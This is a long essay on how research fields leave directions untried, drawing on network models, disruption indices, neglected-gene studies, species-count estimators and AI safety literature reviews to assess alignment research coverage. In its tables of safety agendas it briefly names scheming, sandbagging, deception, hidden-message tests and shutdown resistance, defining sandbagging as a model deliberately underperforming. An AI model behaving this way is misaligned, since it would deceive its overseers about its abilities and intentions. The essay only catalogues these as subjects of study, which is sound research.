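Convergence leaves more good directions untried than an even spread does in every case, including when all ten popular directions are good. But in that case researchers recognise more good directions by converging, because 16 attempts at a good direction are almost always enough to show its worth and two often aren't.

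The second row is the case that critics of consensus agendas have in mind, where popular directions are no better than average and most repeated attempts go to bad ones. Someone who thinks the field is in this position has to argue that its shared judgement is poor, not just that its effort is concentrated.

### What happens when everyone shares results

Researchers who learn quickly from each other can also give up on a good method too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choosing between methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks best and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everybody hears about them, they may all switch to the other one, and then nobody produces the results that would correct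 the mistake.

Zollman found that in some circumstances a community is more reliable, but slower to reach an answer, when its members know less about each other's results. As a simpler example, suppose four groups plan to try the same good direction, one after another. Each attempt takes two researcher-years and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the direction's worth. If the other three groups cancel their plans when they hear that the first attempt failed, the community recognises the direction only 30 per cent of the time. If no group hears about the others' results, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. But when the direction is bad, the isolated groups use eight researcher-years finding that out instead of two.

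The effect is relevant to small fields because a misleading result can do more damage when there are few others to outweigh it. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) explains that in a bigger network, accurate results from other people are more likely to swamp a misleading one. A small field whose members all read the same forum seems particularly vulnerable.

However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefit of less communication depends on the model's parameters. The benefit fades when one method is clearly better than the other or when each scientist collects more data, because a misleading run of results is then less likely. Alignment researchers often run small experiments whose results are hard to interpret, so their situation is closer to the conditions under which the benefit appears. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues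 question whether and how such models can inform real scientific communities, and reducing communication would be a drastic response to such a fragile result.

Other researchers have studied problems with many possible solutions instead of two. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people searching a rugged landscape, where a small change to a solution can make it much better or worse. Each person could copy a more successful contact or try changes of their own. Densely connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups found better solutions in the long run, because their members' solutions stayed different for longer.

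Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with real people in *Collaborative learning in networks* and found no evidence that slower networks were superior. In 256 online experiments, each with 16 people searching for the best solution to a complex problem, networked groups generally did better than the same number of people working alone. Individuals did worse when they explored, but their exploring helped the group. Sparse networks did win every time in a later series of 16 data-science competitions, though participants in those adopted a solution only if it was better than their own.

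How people learn from each other may explain these conflicting results. Barkoczi and Galesic, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that well-connected groups do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts, while sparse groups do better when people copy the most successful person. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) compares copying with combining different perspectives to find new solutions. In its model, groups whose members only copy do better in sparse networks but often do worse than people working alone, while people who combine perspectives benefit from being well connected.

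Alignment researchers both copy their successful contacts and collaborate with each other. Someone who starts a project on sparse autoencoders because a leading laboratory had a striking result is copying, and judging by the models, a field full of such people would do better with less contact. An interpretability researcher and a specialist in formal methods who design a new kind of test together are collaborating, and more contact should help them. Nobody seems to have measured how common each behaviour is.

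### Small fields and large ones

A small field is likely to converge more than a large one because one person or institution can influence a larger share of it. A mentor with ten fellows supervises a fifth of a field of 50 people, but 0.2 per cent of a field of 5,000. One funder, conference or persuasive essay can reach nearly everybody in a small field. This makes small fields more variable but not always narrower, because an unusual mentor can change a small field's direction as easily as a conventional one can.

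Small fields also look narrow simply because they have few people. Ten people can't work full time on more than ten directions. Even if 20 attempts were assigned at random among 100 directions, they would cover only about 18 of them. A small field has converged only if it covers fewer directions than its size allows.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), the largest study of the question, suggests the opposite. It analysed 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, along with 1.8 billion citations. Chu and Evans argue that researchers who face too many new papers have to judge each one by how it relates to a few famous ones. Authors then present their work as an extension of something well known, and original ideas compete for so little attention that none spreads across the field.

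As fields grew, citations became more concentrated. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans estimate that the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

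They also used a measure of *disruption*, which depends on whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite its sources. Let i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

A paper's disruption score, D, runs from −1 to 1. In an example from *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026), three later papers cite the paper but not its references, two cite both, and one cites only the references, so D is (3 − 2)/6, or 1/6. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced its sources, and a negative score suggests that it has built on them. Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if its score was above zero.

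| Papers a year in the field | Share that are disruptive | Number implied | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about 27 times as many disruptive ones and seven times as many highly disruptive ones. An additional paper in a large field is therefore less likely to open something new, but the field as a whole still opens more than a small one. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure. In medicine, 0.47 per cent of papers opened a gap for later work to fill, compared with 5.78 per cent in art, but that was still 35,840 papers.

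Citations are also an indirect guide to what people work on. Two researchers can cite the same famous paper and pursue unrelated directions, and many highly cited papers describe methods that whole fields use. Chu and Evans mention that the most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 paper on a way to measure protein, has held its position every year since 1982, although few people would call that field stagnant. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) argues that methods papers can't explain the whole result, at least in physics, because the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods.

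### Arguments over the disruption index

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) make a serious criticism of the measure in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Reference lists have become much longer, which increases k and pushes D towards zero. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

Chu and Evans's main figure avoids that problem because it depends only on whether D is above or below zero, but longer reference lists can affect the sign too. Suppose someone who cites a paper has an independent 3 per cent chance of also citing any one of its references. If the paper has 7 references, 81 per cent of the papers citing it would cite none of them, and it would usually count as disruptive. With 24 references the share falls to 48 per cent, and with 51 to 21 per cent, so the paper would usually stop counting as disruptive without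 being any less original.

Petersen and colleagues suspect that anything that grows over time will appear to be correlated with falling disruption. Field size usually grows over time, so their objection also applies to Chu and Evans. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for reference lists and other factors in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, the remaining trend in disruption was too small to matter.

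Missing data can distort the index in the same direction. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that a paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, even if its references are only missing from the database. Older records are missing references more often, and critics have argued that this alone produces the apparent decline in disruption across science.

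Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that those critics themselves used poor data, which counted 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books as research papers. After removing every work without references, Park and colleagues still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They were defending their own earlier finding, but they also cite studies that measured disruption without citations, for instance from the text of patents.

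*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies and reports that the large majority found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it, so the list is not an independent check. The exceptions are more relevant to alignment, because many come from young or fast-changing fields. One study found that AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014. Another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades, so even within AI the trend depends on whether one counts papers or patents.

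### Size and age

A more basic difficulty with using Chu and Evans's result as evidence about small fields is that fields usually get older as they get larger, and age could produce the same pattern. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they cannot directly rule out that small, new fields explore several lines of inquiry until they settle on a fruitful set of leading papers, which then helps the field grow. On this explanation, a large field's canon would have formed before the field grew and stayed fixed because it was worth keeping.

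They tried to separate the two statistically. After controlling for calendar year, a tenfold increase in a field's yearly papers raised the year-to-year correlation of its 50 leading papers by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Accepted safety papers at the three main conferences have increased about 111-fold since 2019. If the estimate applied, that growth would have stabilised the field's canon as much as 31 years of ageing. The estimate probably doesn't apply well here, because the field started with nine papers a year, too few to have 50 leading ones. But it does suggest that growth can give a young field the kind of stable canon found in older ones.

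Rapid growth may itself strengthen the hold of established papers on a field. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found that leading papers in many disciplines have become older and harder to displace. They then built a model in which researchers find some papers by chance and otherwise tend to cite those that already have many citations. In the model, exponential growth of the literature alone made established papers steadily more dominant. Each wave of newcomers to such a field learns from papers that are already famous and adds to their lead by citing them.

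Chu and Evans found that even veteran scholars cite the leading papers more as their field grows, and that the field's current size affects their citation habits far more than its size when they entered. An alignment researcher who joined when the field had thirty people may therefore read and cite much like a newcomer.

### Which kind of field alignment is

Alignment and the rest of technical safety produce about a thousand conference papers a year. As a separate field, they would be at the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where about half of all papers are disruptive. The share would be lower if they were counted as part of machine learning, a much larger field. The three conferences alone accepted 12,249 papers in 2025, a size at which Chu and Evans's figures imply that about a quarter would be disruptive, and machine learning as a whole publishes far more.

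The second description seems to fit conference papers better. Most of the researchers who write them now work in ordinary machine learning departments and companies, outside the dedicated safety organisations. They submit to the same reviewers as everyone else and need results that those reviewers recognise. The largest topics, interpretability, alignment training and robustness, suit them because all three allow experiments on existing models with measurable results. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice would mean for an AI system, has 27 papers in eight years.

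The specialist community around LessWrong, MATS and the dedicated organisations is more like a small field. Its members know each other's work, depend on a few funders and mentors, and can change direction quickly when a respected person changes their mind. It also supports some work that rarely appears at conferences, such as control. Its members converge because of trust and shared funding more than overload. The disruption studies provide little evidence about this community because much of its work appears in blog posts and reports that citation databases don't cover.

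The two groups are therefore likely to miss different directions. Work that needs three years of theory before its first result will be hard to publish at a machine learning conference, but some specialists might support it. Work that contradicts what most specialists believe about superintelligence might be easier to pursue in a university department where nobody has heard the arguments against it. Directions that suit neither group are the most likely to stay unexplored, whether or not they are any good.

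Neither group has kept the same agendas for long. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on monitoring, deception and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing over the same period. Researchers do leave popular topics, although many seem to move to the same new ones.

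## Measuring what a field has left untried

There is no complete list of possible research directions in AI alignment against which to check the field's coverage. Biologists, however, know nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, and anyone can look up how many papers deal with each. Researchers can therefore identify neglected genes largely by counting papers, then ask whether the field's size or age would have predicted that neglect.

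### Human genes

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 sources of data on human genes. Five per cent of the genes accounted for half of the publications, and 27 per cent had never been the subject of a full publication.

If biologists had chosen genes at random, most of that neglect would have disappeared early. By the coverage formula e^(−n/D), 27 per cent of genes would still be unstudied after an average of 1.3 papers per gene, but less than 1 per cent after five. Biologists have published far more than five papers per gene. Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, counted about 200,000 publications on protein kinases alone, the enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. There are 518 of them, so each had nearly 400 publications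 on average.

Isserlin and colleagues also tested whether a complete list changes what people study. Biologists published the full set of human kinases in 2002. Up to then, 84 per cent of kinase publications had dealt with the same 50 kinases. Those 50 received 77 per cent of publications between 2003 and 2008, and 74 per cent in 2009. The 300 least-studied kinases of 2002, more than half of the family, received only 5 per cent in 2009.

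The years after 2002 were a good test of whether research spreads out as a field grows, because biologists produced about 120,000 publications on kinases in that time, compared with 80,000 in the previous half-century. The extra work barely changed how research was divided among kinases, but it did reach the neglected ones. If 2009 was typical, each of the 50 most popular kinases received about 250 publications a year, and each of the 300 least popular received about three. A field can therefore concentrate heavily on a few subjects and still have tried nearly all of them at least once.

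The field's age was no better a guide to how much it had left untried. According to Stoeger and colleagues, inequality in how much different genes are studied has hardly changed since 2000, and the 16 per cent of genes that biologists had reported by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. At the rate biologists were taking up new genes, studying all genes sufficiently would take at least another five decades.

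A gene's own properties predicted its popularity much better. Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model on 430 chemical, physical and biological features of nearly 13,000 genes, then tested it on genes they had left out of training. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers of publications was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Fifteen features accounted for almost all of the model's predictive power. One was how sensitive the gene is to mutation, which partly reflects its importance. Many of the others, such as the gene's length and how much of its protein common laboratory cells contain, affect how easy the gene was to study with older methods. Adding the number of publications on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, raised the correlation to 0.87.

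Most of those old obstacles are gone. For 83 per cent of the genes without a full publication, biologists already had data that could guide an experiment. Biologists have still neglected these genes, which suggests that an alignment direction could also stay unexplored for years after the tools to pursue it become available.

### Tools and aim

A second protein family, the nuclear receptors, comes close to a controlled test of what draws researchers in. People have 48 of these proteins, which respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists discovered about 30 of them at roughly the same time in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did, so differences in age cannot explain why some of these became popular. By 2009, researchers could buy a high-quality chemical to switch the receptor on or off for each of the 19 most-cited receptors, but for only two of the other 29.

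Isserlin and colleagues found that publications on a receptor rose soon after a chemical tool for studying it became available. A genetic link to a disease attracted early interest, but the tools seemed to matter more in the long run. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate cause from correlation, since some receptors may have been easier to study and also easier to make chemicals for. Still, drug companies had tried to make chemicals for all the receptors, so their prior opinions about which ones were promising probably don't explain the pattern. TransformerLens may have had a similar effect on interpretability research.

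Biologists do favor promising genes to some extent. The most-studied genes are three to five times more likely than the least-studied to be highly sensitive to mutation, or to be linked to a human trait in large genetic surveys. But Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes receive about 13 times as much attention. This doesn't prove that the balance is wrong, because the best division of effort need not be proportional to each gene's promise. A gene three times more likely to matter could reasonably get nearly all of the early work.

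Some of the neglected genes were worth studying. One called C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and often turned up in surveys of gene activity. Nobody followed it up until experiments showed that it helps regulate the junctions that hold neighbouring cells together. On average, however, genes without a full publication turn up less often in large experiments than the others do, so a smaller proportion of them are probably worth studying.

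Other biologists have since looked for the stage at which little-studied genes drop out of research. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) covers experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Little-studied genes are often among the hits, but researchers shift their attention to familiar genes when they summarise and write up the results, and later studies keep that focus. Something similar could happen in alignment if a researcher leaves an odd result out of a paper because no established agenda connects to it. The direction would then look unexplored even though someone had found a promising start.

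Research on COVID-19 shows that a new field can inherit old habits. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists were ignoring human genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already popular before the pandemic. These blind spots went back decades, though the field was only months old. It was too early to know which of the genes were important, or whether slower follow-up studies would correct the pattern. Alignment researchers trained in machine learning may likewise have brought blind spots from that field.

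### Pairs of chemicals

Chemists and biologists also choose which substances to study together. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built a network from nearly 6.5 million medical abstracts published between 1934 and 2008, linking two chemicals whenever the same article dealt with both. The network contained 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. Those chemicals form 16.4 billion possible pairs, so scientists had studied at most about half of one per cent of them together.

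The other 99.5 per cent are not all missed opportunities, since most pairs of chemicals have no interesting connection. But scientists were also six times likelier to repeat a known link than to create a new one, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), and the ratio held steady over 25 years as the number of possible new links grew rapidly. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but the results varied more, and the researchers concluded that the extra citations did not justify the risk.

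Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, then compared scientists' actual choices with more efficient ones. They modeled science as a series of experiments that uncover a network of molecules, and tested thousands of search strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient strategies became riskier as a field matured, trying more distant connections once researchers had tested the obvious ones. Real scientists instead concentrated increasingly on central, well-studied molecules. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), which shares authors with this work, adds that the more conservative choices accompanied growth and density in the field, and lower rates of publishable discovery.

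This is some of the best evidence that a field's maturity affects how well its members search. It partly supports the argument from youth, because a young field still has many untested connections close to its main topics. But it weakens the complaint about consensus agendas. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments are likely to reveal something. If alignment is still at that stage, researchers who stay near the popular agendas may be searching sensibly.

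When research is measured by the links it reports between molecules, a new link counts as a discovery whether or not anyone finds a use for it, and repeating a known link counts as conservative even when the first result badly needed checking. Alignment also has no agreed set of units comparable to molecules, so it is hard to say how far apart two research directions are.

In *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, He and Zhang (2009) analysed three decades of discoveries about interactions between yeast genes and proteins. They found that scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, which suggests that what remains is less important on average. But scientists also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *The clinical trials puzzle* models drug development, where companies keep returning to proteins that others have already targeted, so they test only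 about 21 new targets a year.

### Asteroids, mammals and elements

In some fields, discovery has become harder. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, measured this by the size of what people found, assuming that large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones. For chemical elements he assumed the reverse, because heavy elements are rarer and less stable. He then fitted an exponential decline to the data for each field.

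| Discovery | Measure of ease | Decline per year | Years to halve | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1802–2008 | Average diameter | 2.5% | 28 | 93% |
| Mammal species, 1760–2003 | Average body weight | 2.5% | 27 | 31% |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.7% | 93 | 35% |

The curve fits asteroids very well and the other two poorly. The fit for mammals may be poor partly because a single whale or elephant can dominate the average weight for a year.

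The field's age therefore predicted the size of the next asteroid but not how many were left. The number of known asteroids has grown roughly exponentially, while each decade zoologists have described about 250 new mammal species and chemists have added about four elements. Arbesman explains this by treating the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease. If each find becomes 2.5 per cent harder a year but effort and instruments improve by the same amount, the number of finds per year stays constant.

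Anatomists finished discovering the major organs of the human body in 1880, when Ivar Sandström found the parathyroid gland, and no amount of further work could have added another. Astronomers had also been searching for a long time, but they still had a vast number of small objects to find. Nobody could have identified this difference from the age of the two fields or the number of people in them.

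If alignment resembles astronomy, researchers will find the most important directions early and then a very large number of minor ones. AE Studio's claim that the unexplored space is vast would be true, but most of the remaining directions would matter little.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how many items remain unseen from the number of items seen only once or twice. Suppose 200 applicants to a research fellowship each propose one project. The proposals cover 60 directions, of which 30 come up once and 10 twice.

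The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next proposal will be in a new direction. If n is the number of proposals and f1 the number of directions that came up once, the chance is about

f1/n.

Of the 200 proposals, 30 suggest a direction that no other applicant proposed. If one of the 200 had arrived last, it would have been new only if it were among those 30. A randomly chosen last proposal therefore has a 30/200, or 15 per cent, chance of being new.

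The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the total number of directions. If S is the number that have come up at all and f2 the number that came up twice, the total is at least

S + f1²/(2 f2).

In the example this is 60 + 900/20, or 105, so the applicants have missed at least 45 directions. The more directions that come up once rather than twice, the more have probably not come up at all.

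The formula allows some directions to be much more popular than others. Suppose the number of times direction i comes up in a sample of this size follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i. The expected number of directions that nobody proposes, f0, is the sum of e^(−λ_i) over all directions. The expected f1 is the sum of λ_i e^(−λ_i), and the expected f2 is half the sum of λ_i² e^(−λ_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f1² can't be larger than f0 × 2f2, so f0 is at least f1²/(2 f2). The two sides are equal if every direction is equally popular, as Kornish and Ulrich assumed in their main calculation. Otherwise the true total is higher than the formula's estimate.

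Like Kornish and Ulrich's totals, the estimate covers only what similar people would eventually propose. An astronomer in 1850 could have used repeated sightings to estimate how many asteroids other telescopes of the time would find, but not how many were too faint for any of them to detect. Similarly, no one could have used proposals from 2020 to estimate how many directions would open when models began to reason at length in writing.

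The formulas also don't depend on whether the directions are good. The estimate would be 105 whether all the proposals were brilliant or all were hopeless. Someone might apply the formulas to the good directions alone, but they would need to have tried the directions to know which were good, and an attempt at a good direction may not show that it is good.

Both estimates also assume that people choose independently. An idea space can look smaller than it is when people converge on the same topics. If all 200 applicants picked from the same list of 60 recommended projects, each project would come up more than three times on average, few would come up only once, and the estimated number of missing directions would be close to zero. Coordination can make the space look larger than it is. If the applicants agreed to avoid each other's topics, every direction would come up once, and the Good-Turing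 estimate of the chance of finding a new one would be 100 per cent.

### Counting agendas in the Shallow Review

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the closest thing alignment has to a list of genes. It sorts a year of papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas and includes the entry on AE Studio's neglected approaches. The table covers 19 of the agendas. Twelve are in the evaluations section of the web version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), and seven are about changing or steering a model's behaviour.

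| Outputs listed | Number of agendas | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 1 | Iterative alignment before a model's final training |
| 3 | 1 | Self-replication tests |
| 4 | 2 | Inoculation prompting; steering |
| 5 | 3 | General-intelligence metrics; hidden-message tests; in-context learning |
| 6–9 | 3 | Weapons knowledge (6); scheming (7); sandbagging (9) |
| 11–13 | 4 | Situational awareness (11); using AI to align AI (12); autonomy (13); deception (13) |
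| 16–20 | 3 | Iterative alignment in later training (16); unlearning (18); other evaluations (20) |
| 34–57 | 2 | Capability tests (34); red-teaming (57) |

These agendas have 244 outputs in total. None has exactly one output (f1 = 0), and one has exactly two (f2 = 1). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next output belongs to a new agenda is therefore 0/244, or zero. Chao1 gives a total of 19 + 0/2, or 19 agendas. That is technically correct as a minimum but useless, because the review contains about 50 more. Both formulas require a random sample of outputs, but selecting whole sections of a catalogue includes every output of some agendas and none of the others.

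A complete list of the agendas would not solve the problem, because people drew the boundaries after seeing the papers. *Methodology*, Arb Research's page on how its team compiled the review, describes splitting and merging agendas along the way. An editor who finds an isolated paper has good reason to put it in a broader category instead of creating an agenda for it. The team also moved agendas with no public output that year to the end of the review, so some of the unseen directions whose number Chao1 is supposed to estimate already had names.

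The same problem is clearer in the conference papers. None of their 17 topics contains only one paper, so both formulas imply that nothing is missing. They give this result only because the papers were sorted into a short list of broad topics fixed in advance.

Splitting a single category can greatly change the Chao1 estimate. "Other evaluations" contains 20 papers on properties such as honesty, resistance to being shut down, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If each paper were a separate direction, there would be 38 types of work instead of 19, with 20 appearing once and one appearing twice, and the estimated total would be 238. If the papers instead fell into three groups of six or seven, the estimate would be 21.

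Counting research directions instead of agendas requires many more decisions about what belongs together. The 16 outputs listed under "Iterative alignment at post-train-time", which covers changes to a model after its initial training, include two on training models to confess, one of which is Li and colleagues' paper on confessing hidden objectives. A strict reader might count only these two as the same direction and treat the other 14 as separate. A more lenient reader might also group two papers on learning from people's unreliable feedback, and four on learning from people's preferences between answers.

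| How someone sorts the 16 outputs | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one agenda, like the review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Leniently | 11 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 27 |
| Strictly | 15 | 14 | 1 | 88% | 113 |

Both readers' choices seem defensible from the papers' titles, but their estimates differ by a factor of four. Kornish and Ulrich had the same difficulty with classroom ideas, and comparing research directions takes much more expertise. A useful estimate for alignment would need several researchers to sort a random sample of projects without seeing each other's categories. Even then, it would count only the kinds of project people already propose.

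### Changes between editions

Another approach is to compare the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Arb Research team's review to see which agendas are new. The number of links rose from about 200 to 300 and then 800. *Methodology* attributes this both to the field's growth and to a more thorough search. It puts the field's growth at about 20 per cent a year, which on its own would have raised 300 links to 360. Accepted safety papers at the three main conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, and growth at that rate would have raised the number of links to 600. By either measure, part of the increase came from the more thorough search.

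Many apparently new agendas are old work under new headings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had a general entry for capability and safety tests, one for red-teaming and one for strange behaviour in models. The 2025 edition has twelve agendas in its evaluations section, but at least five of them already had their own papers listed in the 2024 edition: situational awareness, sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms), scheming, weapons knowledge and hidden messages.

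Other changes come from a decision to organise the review more by type of solution and less by well-known people. The 2024 edition had entries for particular groups' work, such as EleutherAI's on interpretability and Simplex's on what a model has to keep track of to predict text. The 2025 edition has a new section on representation geometry, the study of how a model's internal activity is arranged, and Simplex's work could move there without any change in the research. The top-level division also changed, from controlling models versus understanding them to research that looks inside models versus research that doesn't.

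A heading that disappears between editions does not necessarily mean that work has stopped. The entry on strange behaviour in models is missing from the 2025 evaluations section, but the 2024 edition had already described it as an input to other research and not really an agenda. Better evidence comes from the 2025 edition's separate "graveyard" for agendas that the team knew to be inactive, and from the team's checks with people involved in most of the agendas that had produced nothing public.

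Inoculation prompting looks more like a real addition. Researchers worry that a model that learns a mild form of misbehaviour in training may become more inclined to misbehave in general. To make this less likely, they explicitly ask for the mild misbehaviour during training. The method has a distinct mechanism, several groups of authors and four listed outputs. A reader can tell it is new from what the researchers do, without relying on where the review places it.

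Independent lists could give a better estimate of what each one misses. Suppose one team lists 70 agendas, another lists 60, and 50 appear on both lists. The second team has found 50 of the first team's 70, or 71 per cent. If it found the same share of all agendas, there are about 84 in total. The yearly editions are unsuitable for this method because the 2025 team started from the 2024 list, so an agenda missing from one edition was more likely to be missing from the next. By their own description, the editions also mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. Two teams that both favoured such work would overlook the same early or unpublished work, and the estimated total would be too low.

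### What alignment researchers think

A simpler method is to ask people in the field. Berg and colleagues did so in their 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Respondents generally did not think that current agendas strongly covered the space of plausible approaches. They also called for new approaches in many of their free-text answers. Berg and colleagues chart the distribution of ratings and have released the anonymised data.

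The result depends partly on the wording. Someone who thinks researchers have tried half of the plausible approaches could reasonably disagree that coverage is strong, and so could someone who thinks they have tried a hundredth. The respondents also had to judge for themselves which approaches were plausible and how many there were, although nobody can count them.

AE Studio sought responses through a LessWrong post, offering to give $40 to charity for each eligible one. The donations for alignment researchers came to about $3,720, which corresponds to 93 people. Eighteen per cent of these researchers said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation, and their stated affiliations included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. But the post is unlikely to have reached many of the academics who write most of the conference papers, and people dissatisfied with existing agendas may have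 been more willing to take part.

AE Studio's interest in neglected approaches also matters because the company uses the survey to argue for them. Berg and colleagues acknowledge their enthusiasm for them and say they tried to separate the results from their own views. Publishing the data makes that easier to check, but it can't correct for who answered or how the questions were worded.

The same respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, which already attract a lot of work, and least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches. Berg and colleagues say the neglected approaches they want to pursue would probably fall into the theoretical group. This complicates AE Studio's interpretation, because the people who thought the field had gaps were not especially keen on the area where AE Studio expects to find them.

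Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. The respondents may equally have had good reasons for their preferences and have been thinking of different gaps. They also predicted very accurately which directions their colleagues would favour, which suggests that their 125 answers were not independent.

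At least three quarters of the safety papers at the main conferences have appeared since the survey. Its respondents were judging a much smaller body of work, so their answers can't show whether newer researchers have filled the gaps or joined agendas that were already popular.

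## What this says about one direction nobody is working on

Most researchers AE Studio surveyed thought alignment had gaps, but someone choosing a project needs to know whether a particular untried direction is good. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the only evidence about a direction is that nobody has tried it, the rule gives the chance that it is good as the share of untried directions that are good.

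### The chance that an untried direction is good

The earlier example had 5,000 directions, 500 of them good, and 1,600 attempts. Blind search leaves 363 good directions and 3,268 bad ones untried, so the chance that an untried direction is good is 363/3,631, or 10 per cent. That is the same as before anyone started, because blind searchers miss good and bad directions equally often. If researchers are ten times more likely to try a good direction than a bad one (an aim of 10), 93 good and 3,802 bad ones remain, and the chance falls to 93/3,895, or 2.4 per cent. With an aim of 50, it is 33/4,296, or 0.8 per cent.

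So a field can have many good directions left even though a randomly chosen untried one is probably poor. If each attempt takes two researcher-years, the 93 good directions would keep 93 people busy for two years. But someone picking untried directions at random would need about 42 attempts, or 84 researcher-years, to find each good one.

The effect of field size is easier to see in odds. If bad directions have received x attempts each on average and the aim is A, a bad direction stays untried with probability e^(−x) and a good one with probability e^(−Ax). Learning that a direction is untried therefore multiplies the odds that it is good by

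e^(−(A−1)x).

With 1,600 attempts and an aim of 10, x is 0.168 and the multiplier is 0.22, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to about 1:41. The table gives the resulting chances for fields that have searched different amounts.

| Attempts so far | Aim of 1 | Aim of 10 | Aim of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| 800 | 10% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1,600 | 10% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 3,200 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

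Even if researchers have excellent taste, neglect is weak evidence against a direction when a field has made only 200 attempts, but strong evidence after 3,200. So in a small, young field, the fact that nobody works on a direction is weaker evidence that it is worthless. Neglect is still not a reason to choose a direction, since no figure in the table exceeds 10 per cent, the share of good directions in the whole space.

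Neglect would count in a direction's favour only if researchers were *less* likely to try good directions than bad ones. Wentworth comes close to claiming this in the argument about streetlights. Even then, with an aim of 0.5, neglect would raise the chance that the direction is good only from 10 to 11.6 per cent.

Only attempts that could have reached the direction are relevant, so the direction's age can matter more than the field's. If the direction opened a year ago, when the field was making 310 attempts a year, and nobody has tried it since, an aim of 10 gives a chance of 7.6 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent. If only a tenth of the field's 1,600 attempts came from people with the equipment to try it, the chance is 8.7 per cent.

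### Why a direction may look empty

So far, "untried" has meant that nobody has tried the direction. But a newcomer sees only that there are no papers on it, which can have other causes.

Somebody may have tried the direction and not published the failure. The best-documented case in alignment comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began a set of new research directions in 2017. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its results would stay internal by default. It worried that a deeper understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and its researchers said they thought more freely in private. It accepted that others might waste effort rediscovering the same things.

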